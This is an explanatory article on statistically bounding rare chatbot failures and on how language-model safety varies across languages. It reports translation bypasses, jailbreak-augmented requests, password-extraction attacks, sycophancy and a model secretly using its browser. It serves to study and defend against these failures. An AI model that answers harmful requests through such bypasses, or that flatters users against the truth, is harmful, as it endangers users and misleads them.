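That difference can be built into the rule of three. The failure rate in real use is the sum of *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all kinds of input, and the failure rate in tests is the sum of *q*(*x*)*f*(*x*). Suppose no kind's share of real use is more than *W* times its share of tests. Then, after *n* clean tests,

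Σ *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*) ≤ *W* · Σ *q*(*x*)*f*(*x*) ≤ 3*W*/*n*

In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) worked this out for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They point out that a mismatch has the same effect as discarding all but *n*/*W* of the tests. In one example, 3,000 failure-free tests cover five types of emergency, with only six tests of the rarest type. If the tests match real conditions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.001. If the rarest type makes up 10.2% of real emergencies instead of 0.2%, *W* is 51 and the bound rises to about 0.05.

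For the skewed tests in illustration A, *W* is at least 100. A million clean tests then count as at most 10,000, so the bound is at least 3 in 10,000.

*W* must be at least as high as the highest ratio for any kind of question, so the ratios measured for languages give only a minimum for it. Chinese had a ratio of 5.4 in the comparison of WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, which would reduce a million tests to about 185,000. That ratio is an average over every kind of question people ask in Chinese, weighted by how often testers ask each kind. At least one kind must therefore have a ratio of 5.4 or more, and some may be far higher.

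If testers never try some kind of input, *q* is zero, so the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. If untested kinds make up 1% of use, the weekly number of failures among them could be anything from zero to 180 million.

### Why copied prompts count for less

These formulas treat each test as an independent draw, but public testers copy one another. The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would give the same chance of finding a fault as the tests actually run.

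Suppose the million messages in illustration A, with representative tests, consist of 10,000 different prompts, each sent 100 times. There is a 37% chance that none of the prompts is of the kind that fails. If one of them is, 100 attempts will almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs one time in ten. The chance of missing the fault is therefore about 37%, compared with 0.005% for a million independent tests. The effective sample size here is about 100,000.

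Copies add even less information if the fault depends on wording. Suppose the chatbot always fails on one wording in ten and never on the others. Resending a wording then adds nothing, so the effective sample size falls to 10,000 and the chance of a miss rises to 90%. Since Angell and colleagues found that rewording can change the risk so much, many faults probably fall between these two cases.

The same problem affects the rule of three. If none of WildChat's 9,845 jailbreak attempts had shown some other fault, the rule would give an upper bound of 0.03%. If repeats add no information, the attempts count as only seven tests, and the bound is 35%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include doubts about independence in the calculation, which gives a more cautious bound.

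Test results can also go out of date. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that when nuclear protection software fails a test, engineers have to correct it and start testing from scratch. By that standard, *n* returns to zero whenever a company replaces or retrains the model behind its chatbot. Tests of the old model still provide some evidence about a similar new one, but these formulas can't be used to calculate how much.

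### Forecasting from near misses

Counting each test only as a failure or a success leaves out how close a refusal came to being a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used near misses to forecast failures that had not yet occurred. For each input they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that this exact input produces a specified bad output. The *f* of a whole kind of input is the average of this probability over many wordings.

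In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers then calculated how likely each of four models was to answer each query with one specific harmful sentence. They treated 100 to 1,000 queries as the tests and 10,000 to 90,000 others as real use, and tried to predict the highest probability in the larger set from the smaller one.

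They first convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *f*), using natural logarithms. This spreads out probabilities crowded near zero. A probability of one in a million scores −2.6, one in a hundred scores −1.5, and one in two scores 0.4.

Next they look at how quickly high scores become rare. Let *S* be the share of inputs that score above some value *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of *S* often follows a straight line:

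log *S* = *aψ* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and then extend it.

To forecast the worst of *N* real inputs, they find the score *Q* that one input in *N* exceeds. By definition *S* is 1/*N* at that score, so

log(1/*N*) = *aQ* + *b*

Since log(1/*N*) equals −log *N*, rearranging gives

*Q* = −(log *N* + *b*)/*a*

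The next line of the original paper has a minus sign in front of *b*, apparently by mistake. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) restates the method with a plus sign. The last step turns the score back into a probability, *e* to the power of −*e*<sup>−*Q*</sup>.

This example uses invented values, *a* = −5 and *b* = −14. A test set of 1,000 inputs would cover the first two rows, and the other two are forecasts.

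| One input in | Score it exceeds (*Q*) | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.88 | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | −1.42 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | −0.96 | 7.4% |
| 100,000 | −0.50 | 19% |

Every tenfold increase in the number of inputs raises the score by the same amount. Even the worst input in the test set would usually get a safe reply, but 100,000 inputs are forecast to include one that fails about a fifth of the time. If the sign of *b* were reversed, the formula would give 98% for one input in 1,000, which is plainly wrong for a line fitted to these tests.

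The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some of the rest were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The researchers also tried a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Even 34% is a lot, because forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones: a company may release a model because of them.

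Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many inputs as they had tested. A forecast from a million tests to a week of ChatGPT use would have to cover 18,000 times as many. The researchers expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking it there would take millions or billions of queries.

### When test inputs differ from real ones

The method assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest drawing tests from past use or a small trial release. Public probing doesn't meet this condition. If the ten highest scores all come from English jailbreaks, extending the line fitted to them won't forecast what happens in Khmer.

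Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts can fail even when test prompts have the same distribution as prompts in real use, if the test set happens to miss a rare, risky kind of input. In one experiment, they told a model never to reveal a password and then tried to extract it. The strongest attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 would contain none about 87% of the time. The larger set that stood in for real use usually contained at least one, so the forecast came out too low. With toxic prompts that real users had typed into WildChat's chatbots, the forecast also underestimated the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, for all eleven models tested.

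When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the "real" ones from the other types, the mismatch raised the squared forecast error more than fourfold. They also proved that two distributions can look almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once there are enough inputs. A company therefore can't assume that a small overall difference between *p* and *q* is harmless.

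They solve this by training the model further so that its riskiest scores fall on the line predicted from the tests. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error about 59-fold despite the mismatch, nearly as much as it did without a mismatch. But the training requires samples of the real inputs, so it can't help with kinds of question that nobody has collected.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead specifies a reference distribution of prompts and estimates how often a rare behaviour occurs under it. This makes clear what the probability refers to, but the estimate applies to real use only as far as the reference prompts resemble what people type.

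OpenAI can test under conditions closer to real use because it has its users' conversations. It announced its approach in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. On average, the predicted rates differed from those seen after release by a factor of 1.75. When the researchers used WildChat conversations instead, the factor was 2.44, which gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by testing on older conversations from different users.

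The largest error was about 21-fold. The method predicted that one model would secretly use its web browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, differences in the conversations would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold.

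The sample still leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and anyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so *q* is zero for inputs that occur only there.

Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the skew, but the sample can still be too small to catch a rare failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. By the miss formula, a simulation of a million conversations would miss it 90% of the time.

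## How much safety varies between languages

These calculations all depend on *f*, the chance that a chatbot fails on a given kind of input. Researchers have estimated it for many languages by translating one set of harmful requests, sending every version to the same model and measuring the unsafe rate, which is the share of requests that get an unsafe reply.

### The first measurements

A translation bypass is a harmful request that a model refuses in English but answers in another language. In October 2023, more than six months after GPT-4's release, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translation alone could defeat most of its safeguards. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that the safeguards failed on under 1% of harmful requests in English and on 79% in low-resource languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues' review of 50 studies, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource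 Languages* (2026), reports that the figure stayed below 15% in high-resource languages.

Yong and colleagues counted a request towards the 79% if it drew an unsafe reply in any of a set of low-resource languages. The figure therefore applies to an attacker who can keep switching languages. Someone who writes in only one of those languages would have received unsafe replies less often.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish ordinary users from attackers. They built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine other languages. In one test they sent the translations unchanged, to represent people who write in their own language and get an unsafe answer by accident. In the other they added a jailbreak from a public website, to represent people trying to break the rules.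 The table gives the rates of unsafe answers without the jailbreak.

| Model | English | High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | Mid-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Requests in the low-resource languages were about three times as likely to get an unsafe reply as requests in the high-resource ones. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 28% of requests in Bengali, which has some 285 million native speakers. When Deng and colleagues counted a request as unsafe if it got an unsafe reply in any of the three low-resource languages, GPT-4's rate rose from 10.2% to 22.9%. The 79% looks so large because it was counted the same way.

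With the jailbreak added, language mattered less. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 72% in English and averaged 81% in the other languages, while GPT-4's rates were 28% and 41%. Deng and colleagues had chosen that jailbreak because it had the most votes on the website where testers shared them. The most popular jailbreak there was therefore an English text that worked well in English, while the weakness that mattered to Bengali speakers appeared in academic papers. This is consistent with the idea that public testing overlooks other languages, although one website's ranking can't rule out that a hobbyist had tried translation first.

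Deng and colleagues took 300 of the requests in the first test from Anthropic's published collection of attacks and the other 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Few people would send most of these innocently, so "by accident" describes the test only loosely. The clearest exception is someone in distress, who might ask about self-harm. ChatGPT responded safely to one such question in English and Chinese but tended to give unsafe content in Thai and Swahili.

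MultiJail is also limited because its requests were translated from English. They can show whether a problem that worried an English-speaking tester also occurs in Bengali, but they can't reveal a harm that only a Bengali speaker would think of.

### Three ways to count the same replies

Later studies disagree about how much less safe models are when requests are translated, partly because the studies report different measures. Suppose researchers send a model the same 1,000 harmful requests in English and in another language, with these hypothetical results.

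| | Unsafe in translation | Safe in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Unsafe in English | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The raw unsafe rate in translation is 34% (340 of 1,000 requests), which is 24 percentage points higher than the English rate of 10%. Of the 900 requests that the model handled safely in English, 270 got unsafe responses in translation, a conditional rate of 30%.

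The raw rate measures how the model behaves for speakers of the language. The gap measures how far off a company would be if it relied on an English score, and the conditional rate is the chance that an attacker can get a refused request answered by translating it.

The conditional rate can't fall below zero, so it can't show that a model is safer outside English. Another invented model is safe on only 700 of the 1,000 requests in English. In translation, it is unsafe on 70 of those 700 and on 100 of the other 300. Its raw unsafe rate therefore falls from 30% in English to 17% in the second language, but the conditional rate is 10%, which looks like a weakness in the second language.

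Chance also raises the conditional rate. If a model gave an unsafe reply to any request one time in ten, whatever the language, 90 of the 900 requests with a safe English reply would get an unsafe reply when translated. Sending the English requests a second time would produce the same 10%. A study that reports a conditional rate without that comparison will overstate the effect of translation.

### Later models

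The evaluation company Welo Data tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages, using commercial translation software, an automatic judge and some human checks. It collected more than 210,000 replies, or about 266 per model in each language. The test set included controversial and harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so its unsafe rates aren't directly comparable with those from sets of only harmful requests.

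Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) reports unsafe rates in other languages as gaps from English and sorts the models into groups. The most affected group did well in English, but its unsafe rates rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in other languages. Another group's rates rose by less than 6 points, but only because they were already high in English. A buyer who compared only the gaps would choose the wrong models.

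Among the low-resource languages, the odds of an unsafe reply were 60% to 90% higher for Niger-Congo languages (such as Yoruba and Swahili) and Nilo-Saharan languages than for Indo-European ones. If the unsafe rate were 20% in the Indo-European languages, for example, those odds would mean a rate of 29% to 32% in the African ones. Word order, the only grammatical feature Welo Data tested, made no meaningful difference. Welo Data sells multilingual testing and so has an interest in finding a problem, but its results are consistent with Deng and colleagues' earlier work.

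Other tests suggest that the choice of model matters more than the choice of language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often several freely downloadable models responded unsafely to translated harmful requests. Results for five models and five languages show how much the rates vary.

| Language | Qwen-27B | gpt-oss | Gemma-31B | Llama-70B | Olmo-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 13.9% |
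| Bengali | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 14.0% | 25.1% |
| Albanian | 0.3% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 25.8% |
| Basque | 0.6% | 2.4% | 10.3% | 5.7% | 18.2% |
| Amharic | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 9.6% | 7.8% |

Qwen's model has an unsafe rate under 1% in all five languages, so a high rate in a smaller language isn't inevitable. Of the five, Llama did worst in Bengali, Gemma in Basque and Olmo in Albanian. A tester who found little wrong with Gemma in Bengali would have learned almost nothing about Llama in Bengali or Gemma in Basque.

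The results for commercial models are mixed too. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) tested five models in the European Union's 24 official languages, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 answered harmful requests more often in languages with fewer resources, but the other three models showed no such pattern. None of the five refused harmless requests more often in those languages. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that single translated requests were mostly ineffective against the commercial models it tested.

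Developers still consider the problem unsolved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, warned in July 2026 that safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in low-resource or mixed languages. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites a joint exercise in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute and partner governments translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, of which Swahili was the only African one.

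### Small gaps and missing reports

A small test of one open model suggests what problems may remain after several years of fixes. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with requests from a standard English benchmark. The test ran on a laptop in about two hours. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 requests in English, but it gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog combined.

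None of the 75 English tests produced an unsafe reply, but by the rule of three, the true English rate could still be as high as 4%. Even so, the English result makes equal rates across the six languages very unlikely. The figures for individual languages are much less certain. In one group of 25 Yoruba requests, six replies counted as unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker checked them.

Gaikwad compares the 9.3% with the 79% that Yong and colleagues reported and infers that developers have fixed much of the problem. That comparison overstates the progress because the 79% is for an attacker who could try several languages, and it comes from a different model. Deng and colleagues reported 10.2% for GPT-4 in single low-resource languages, which is close to Gaikwad's figure. But those two studies also used different requests and models, so neither comparison shows how much safety has changed over time.

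Gaikwad also questions how developers would learn of faults in other languages. Companies can fix what people report, but public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news in English, so faster fixes would mainly help with faults that English speakers already know about. Gaikwad accepts that this argument would fail if the databases recorded harms in other languages just as quickly.

A company can overlook such a gap even when its testers include the language. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 10% of harmful requests in one language and 1% in all the others, and one harmful test request in 1,000 is in the weak language. The overall unsafe rate is then 1.009%, which is too close to 1% for anyone to notice the difference.

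### Models that do worse in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of the usual pattern in more than a third of their tests. They ran models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families at several settings that control how random the wording is, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent each configuration every MultiJail request ten times in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 judged whether each of the 1.9 million replies was safe. Two of the researchers, with help from native speakers in three languages, checked a sample of 300 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 at least 93% of the time.

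English had the highest unsafe rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. The Grok configurations had an average unsafe rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often showed the expected pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

The count of 22 overstates how many separate models behave this way, because many of the configurations are one model at different randomness settings. The four DeepSeek configurations also had overall unsafe rates of only about 3%, so their differences between languages are based on few replies. The finding is strongest for Grok.

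Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 53 of the configurations with a second set of requests, XSafety. As before, 22 did worst in English, but eight Grok configurations had left that group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. A model can therefore be weakest in English on one set of requests and in another language on the next. The researchers have no explanation for the reversal. One possibility, which they consider unlikely, is that requests written in English work best in English.

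These results don't contradict Welo Data's. An average over many models can show a loss of safety even if one family gets safer, and a conditional rate would include some translation bypasses even for Grok. Welo Data also tested 78 low-resource languages, while MultiJail has three.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model may give unsafe replies because it is poor at refusing harmful requests in general, because a request is hard to recognise as harmful, or because something goes wrong in one language. The rate of unsafe replies combines these causes. Zhang and colleagues separate them with item response theory, which exam designers use to distinguish a student's ability from a question's difficulty. They treat the model as the student, the harmful request as the question, and a safe reply as the correct answer.

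They estimate four main quantities.

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *θ* | how safe the model is in general |
| *β* | how hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| *γ* | how much harder a language makes all requests |
| *τ* | how much harder one particular request becomes in one particular language |

The probability of a safe reply is

*P*(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

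The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. The term *α* reflects how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones, and *δ* is a model's own strength or weakness in the language. For English, *γ*, *τ* and *δ* are all zero.

Some invented values show how the parts work. Let *α* be 1, *θ* be 2 and *β* be −1. In English the bracket comes to 3, and the chance of an unsafe reply is about 5%. In a language with a *γ* of 0.5, the chance rises to 8%. If the request also has a *τ* of 1.5 in that language, because something about it doesn't carry over, the chance is 27%. For a model with a *δ* of 1, and with *τ* at 0, the chance in that language would be 3%, so the model would be safer there than in English, as Grok is.

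The data alone can't show how much of a difficulty comes from *γ* and how much from *τ*. If every request became harder in Swahili, the language could have one general effect (*γ*) or each request could have its own gap (*τ*). Zhang and colleagues therefore used the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages as fixed points, and assumed that most values of *τ* are close to zero. The estimates of *τ* were similar in each half of the data, but they depend more on the choice of English as the reference. When the researchers made each of the other languages the reference in turn, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared roughly 55 entries, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

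The special gaps were most common in the languages with the least text. In Javanese, *τ* was larger than the general effect of the language for 44% of the requests that weren't fixed points. The figure was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Requests about theft and weapons had larger gaps than those about discrimination. A model can therefore have a respectable average in Swahili and still fail on particular requests, and a tester who tries only five requests may well miss those failures.

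Testing each request only once is also less informative in low-resource languages. Across the ten repetitions, replies in these languages switched between safe and unsafe more often than replies in English, so more of the requests have a probability of eliciting an unsafe reply that is not close to 0 or 1.

### When the model doesn't understand the request

A model that can't understand a harmful request will rarely give a harmful answer. Anyanwu and colleagues measured how much this distorts safety results in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests for Nigeria, 228 of them new, and had them translated by people or by software with a Yoruba linguist's corrections. Two native speakers of each language then marked whether each reply was harmful and, separately, whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

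| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba | Unsafe, Pidgin | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 92% | 12% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 72% | 23% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 8% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 8% | 28% | 87% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 28% | 48% | 52% |

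Four of the six models had lower unsafe rates in Yoruba than in English, but only one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, understood most of the Yoruba requests. Qwen3 32B had the lowest unsafe rate in Yoruba, 1%, but understood only 8% of the requests. In Pidgin, which it mostly understood, its unsafe rate was 28%, twice its rate in English.

Refusals nearly vanished in Yoruba for most of the models. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of requests in English and 1% in Yoruba, and three other models refused none in Yoruba. Some of their replies repeated the request or produced stock phrases about something else. Gemini still refused 55%, so a model can understand Yoruba and refuse harmful requests in it.

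The comprehension scores aren't fully reliable. GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe of a model built mainly for English. It refused nearly half of them, and the speakers who marked the replies may have given short refusals no credit for understanding. They also marked only a sample, about 120 replies per model and language, so each figure has a margin of error of up to nine percentage points. All six models are old, and newer ones may read Yoruba much better.

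Poor comprehension can't explain why Grok gave unsafe replies more often in English. Zhang and colleagues found signs of it in only 2.2% of Grok's replies, and after correction for these, the unsafe rate in English was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in every low-resource language. Grok is newer and larger than most of the systems in the Nigerian study, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it in Yoruba.

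Poor comprehension may also explain other odd results. Olmo's unsafe rate in *How I Aligned Your Model* was 7.8% in Amharic but 25.1% in Bengali, although Amharic has far less text on the web. Olmo may be better at refusing in Amharic, but it could equally be worse at reading it. *The Language Barrier* (2024) compared ten low-resource languages with nine high-resource ones and found that models gave more harmful answers and followed instructions less well in the low-resource languages. Harmful requests that a model can't follow lower its unsafe rate, while weaker refusals raise it, so the overall rate can move in either direction.

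### Translation and judging

Bad translations can create false results. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, models had apparently answered 19 harmful requests in Latvian, but two of the requests had become harmless in translation. Even MultiJail, which native speakers translated, has such errors. In one, a request about starting a car without its key became a request about warming up the car.

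Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. About 11% had noticeable problems or worse, but translation quality explained only around 1% of the variation in *τ*. Mistranslation therefore explains some extreme cases but not the general pattern.

A good translation can still change how a request comes across. The speakers looked at 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme gaps in safety between languages and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned American institutions, and others sounded less threatening or more formal in the new language. Thirty requests are too few to show how common this is.

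Some requests in the set shouldn't count as harmful in any language. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model judged 45 of the 315 English requests to be harmless or mostly harmless. Helping with one of these can look like a safety failure and refusing can look like a success, though a user would see it the other way round.

The judge can change the result even more than the translation does. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026) tested this on replies that models had already written in Yoruba and Zulu. A judge first read the replies in the original language, and an English judge then read Google's English translations of them. For Claude Sonnet in Yoruba, the unsafe rate fell from 41.9% to 14.3%, or from 44 to 15 of 105 replies. The test can't separate the effect of the translation from that of the judge, so neither figure is clearly the right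 one.

The change of method moved Sonnet's rate by nearly 28 percentage points, which is more than most of the gaps between languages. The largest gap Welo Data found was 25 points. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a test in 28 languages in which models acting as judges had trouble with harms that depend on context, such as subtle insults.

Two studies of the same model show how much these choices matter together. Gaikwad found no unsafe replies from Llama 3.1 8B to 75 English requests, while Anyanwu and colleagues put its unsafe rate in English at 34%. Gaikwad used a standard benchmark and an automatic judge. Anyanwu and colleagues used requests about Nigerian politics, ethnic groups and everyday insults, and their human markers also counted flattering stereotypes as harmful. Both English figures are valid, but the gap between either one and a Yoruba rate holds only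 for that set of requests and that marking method.

### Unsafe answers to ordinary questions

Harmful requests are a small part of what people ask, and a model that refuses them all can still give a dangerous answer to someone who means no harm. Lemofouet and colleagues report that Inuwa-Dutse found OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B recommending toxic local products in Hausa and presenting them as safe. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, a gpt-oss model had some of the lowest unsafe rates on harmful requests, at most 2.4% in the languages in the table above. Those rates would give a tester no reason to suspect the Hausa advice.

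Sycophancy is another failure that can occur without a harmful request. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's beliefs whether or not they are true. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six small open models (7 to 24 billion parameters), using a total of 1.1 million test cases across 38 languages and 33 topics, from technology to drug use.

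The models didn't write any answers in this test. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which the model considered more likely. A model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a probability. A reply's score is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

*S* = (1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub>)

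where *N* is the number of tokens in the reply and *P*(*t*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability of the *i*th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the agreeing reply has 20 tokens and a total of −24, and the disagreeing one has 10 tokens and a total of −15. The averages are −1.2 and −1.5, so the model counts as sycophantic on this prompt. Without the averaging, the shorter reply would have won merely by being short.

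Every model was more sycophantic in the five languages that instruction training hardly covers, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. Sarvam-M was slightly less sycophantic in the middle tier of languages, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, than in high-resource languages. Its special training seems to have helped only with the languages it covered.

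Dangerous topics got no extra protection. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap between the best- and worst-served languages was 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics and 19.8 on dangerous topics such as illegal activities. In the worst-served languages, several models preferred the agreeing reply on dangerous topics more than 70% of the time.

Shah and colleagues chose this method so that garbled writing wouldn't affect the results. It does keep bad grammar out, but a model that can't read Khmer still has to prefer one of the two replies, and it might choose the one with more predictable words regardless of what the user said. Part of the measured sycophancy could therefore be incomprehension, which lowers a model's unsafe rate in the Yoruba test but could raise its sycophancy score here. A test with the same two replies and an unrelated prompt would help distinguish incomprehension from sycophancy.

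If the effect is real, users are unlikely to report it, because when the chatbot confirms their mistaken belief, they get the answer they expected.

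## Why safeguards weaken outside English

A chatbot handles a request in several steps, and English has an advantage at each one. Suppose someone asks in Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia, how to open a bank account under a false name. The model splits the text into tokens, converts them into lists of numbers, and then produces a refusal or an answer. A guardrail classifier may check the request and the reply. In a research study, an automatic judge also grades the reply, and it may handle Amharic no better than the chatbot does.

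### Splitting the text into tokens

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together in sample text, so a common English word usually becomes a single token. Rarer sequences are split into smaller pieces, sometimes single bytes, the units in which computers store text. An Amharic letter takes up three bytes, so it can become as many as three tokens.

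Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured this in 20 African languages with 11 tokenizers, mainly on about 2,000 sentences that exist in professional translation in nearly all of those languages. If a text has *W* words and the tokenizer splits it into *N* tokens, its fertility is *F* = *N*/*W*. The premium compares a language with English:

*P* = *F*<sub>language</sub> / *F*<sub>English</sub>

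With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median premium was 1.88. The premium was 7.4 for Amharic and 8.92 for Bambara (a West African language) written in the N'Ko script.

Somide's reading of the premium as the extra number of tokens needed for the same meaning is right only if both versions have the same number of words. If a 20-word English sentence takes 13 words in Amharic, the Amharic version needs 7.4 × 13/20, or about 4.8 times as many tokens. This is still a large disadvantage, because companies that build on these models pay by the token, replies take longer, and a long conversation fills the model's context window sooner.

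It is less clear how much the splitting harms the answers. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models in 16 African languages and found that accuracy tended to fall as the number of tokens per word rose, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons. Languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training text, so the study can't separate the two causes.

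### What the model has learned from

English dominates the text models learn from, while Amharic makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Safety training adds a second imbalance because it relies on human judgements, which Lemofouet and colleagues found are scarce outside the major languages. They also cite evidence that safety training mostly helps in languages the model saw often in initial training. Adding Amharic safety examples to a model trained on little Amharic may therefore help less than adding Spanish examples would help in Spanish.

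*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong and colleagues, notes that developers don't explicitly train models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for safety in African languages. If such a model refuses the Amharic request, it is mostly applying what it learned in other languages. Researchers disagree about where this transfer fails.

### Reading harm inside the model

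A model processes text in a few dozen stages, called layers. Each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in space, and the points for requests that have something in common often lie in the same direction from the rest.

Aziz and colleagues tested whether models detect harm in requests they fail to refuse. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in mid-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Refusal rates differed widely between models, especially in Amharic.

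| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource languages | Harmful requests refused, low-resource languages | Harmful requests refused, Amharic | Harmless requests refused, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 85.6% | 28.8% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama | 83.5% | 32.5% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemma | 94.5% | 70.3% | 72.7% | 14.4% |

In Amharic, Qwen refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones, so its few refusals offered no protection.

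To look for harm in the activations, the researchers took the ten high-resource languages and averaged the activations for harmful requests (*μ*<sub>H</sub>) and for harmless ones (*μ*<sub>N</sub>). The difference between the averages gives a direction that points from harmless to harmful:

*v* = (*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>N</sub>) / ‖*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>N</sub>‖

Dividing by the length of the difference makes *v* one unit long. The harmfulness score of a request *x* with activations *h*(*x*) is then

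*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The score measures how far the request lies along the harmful direction.

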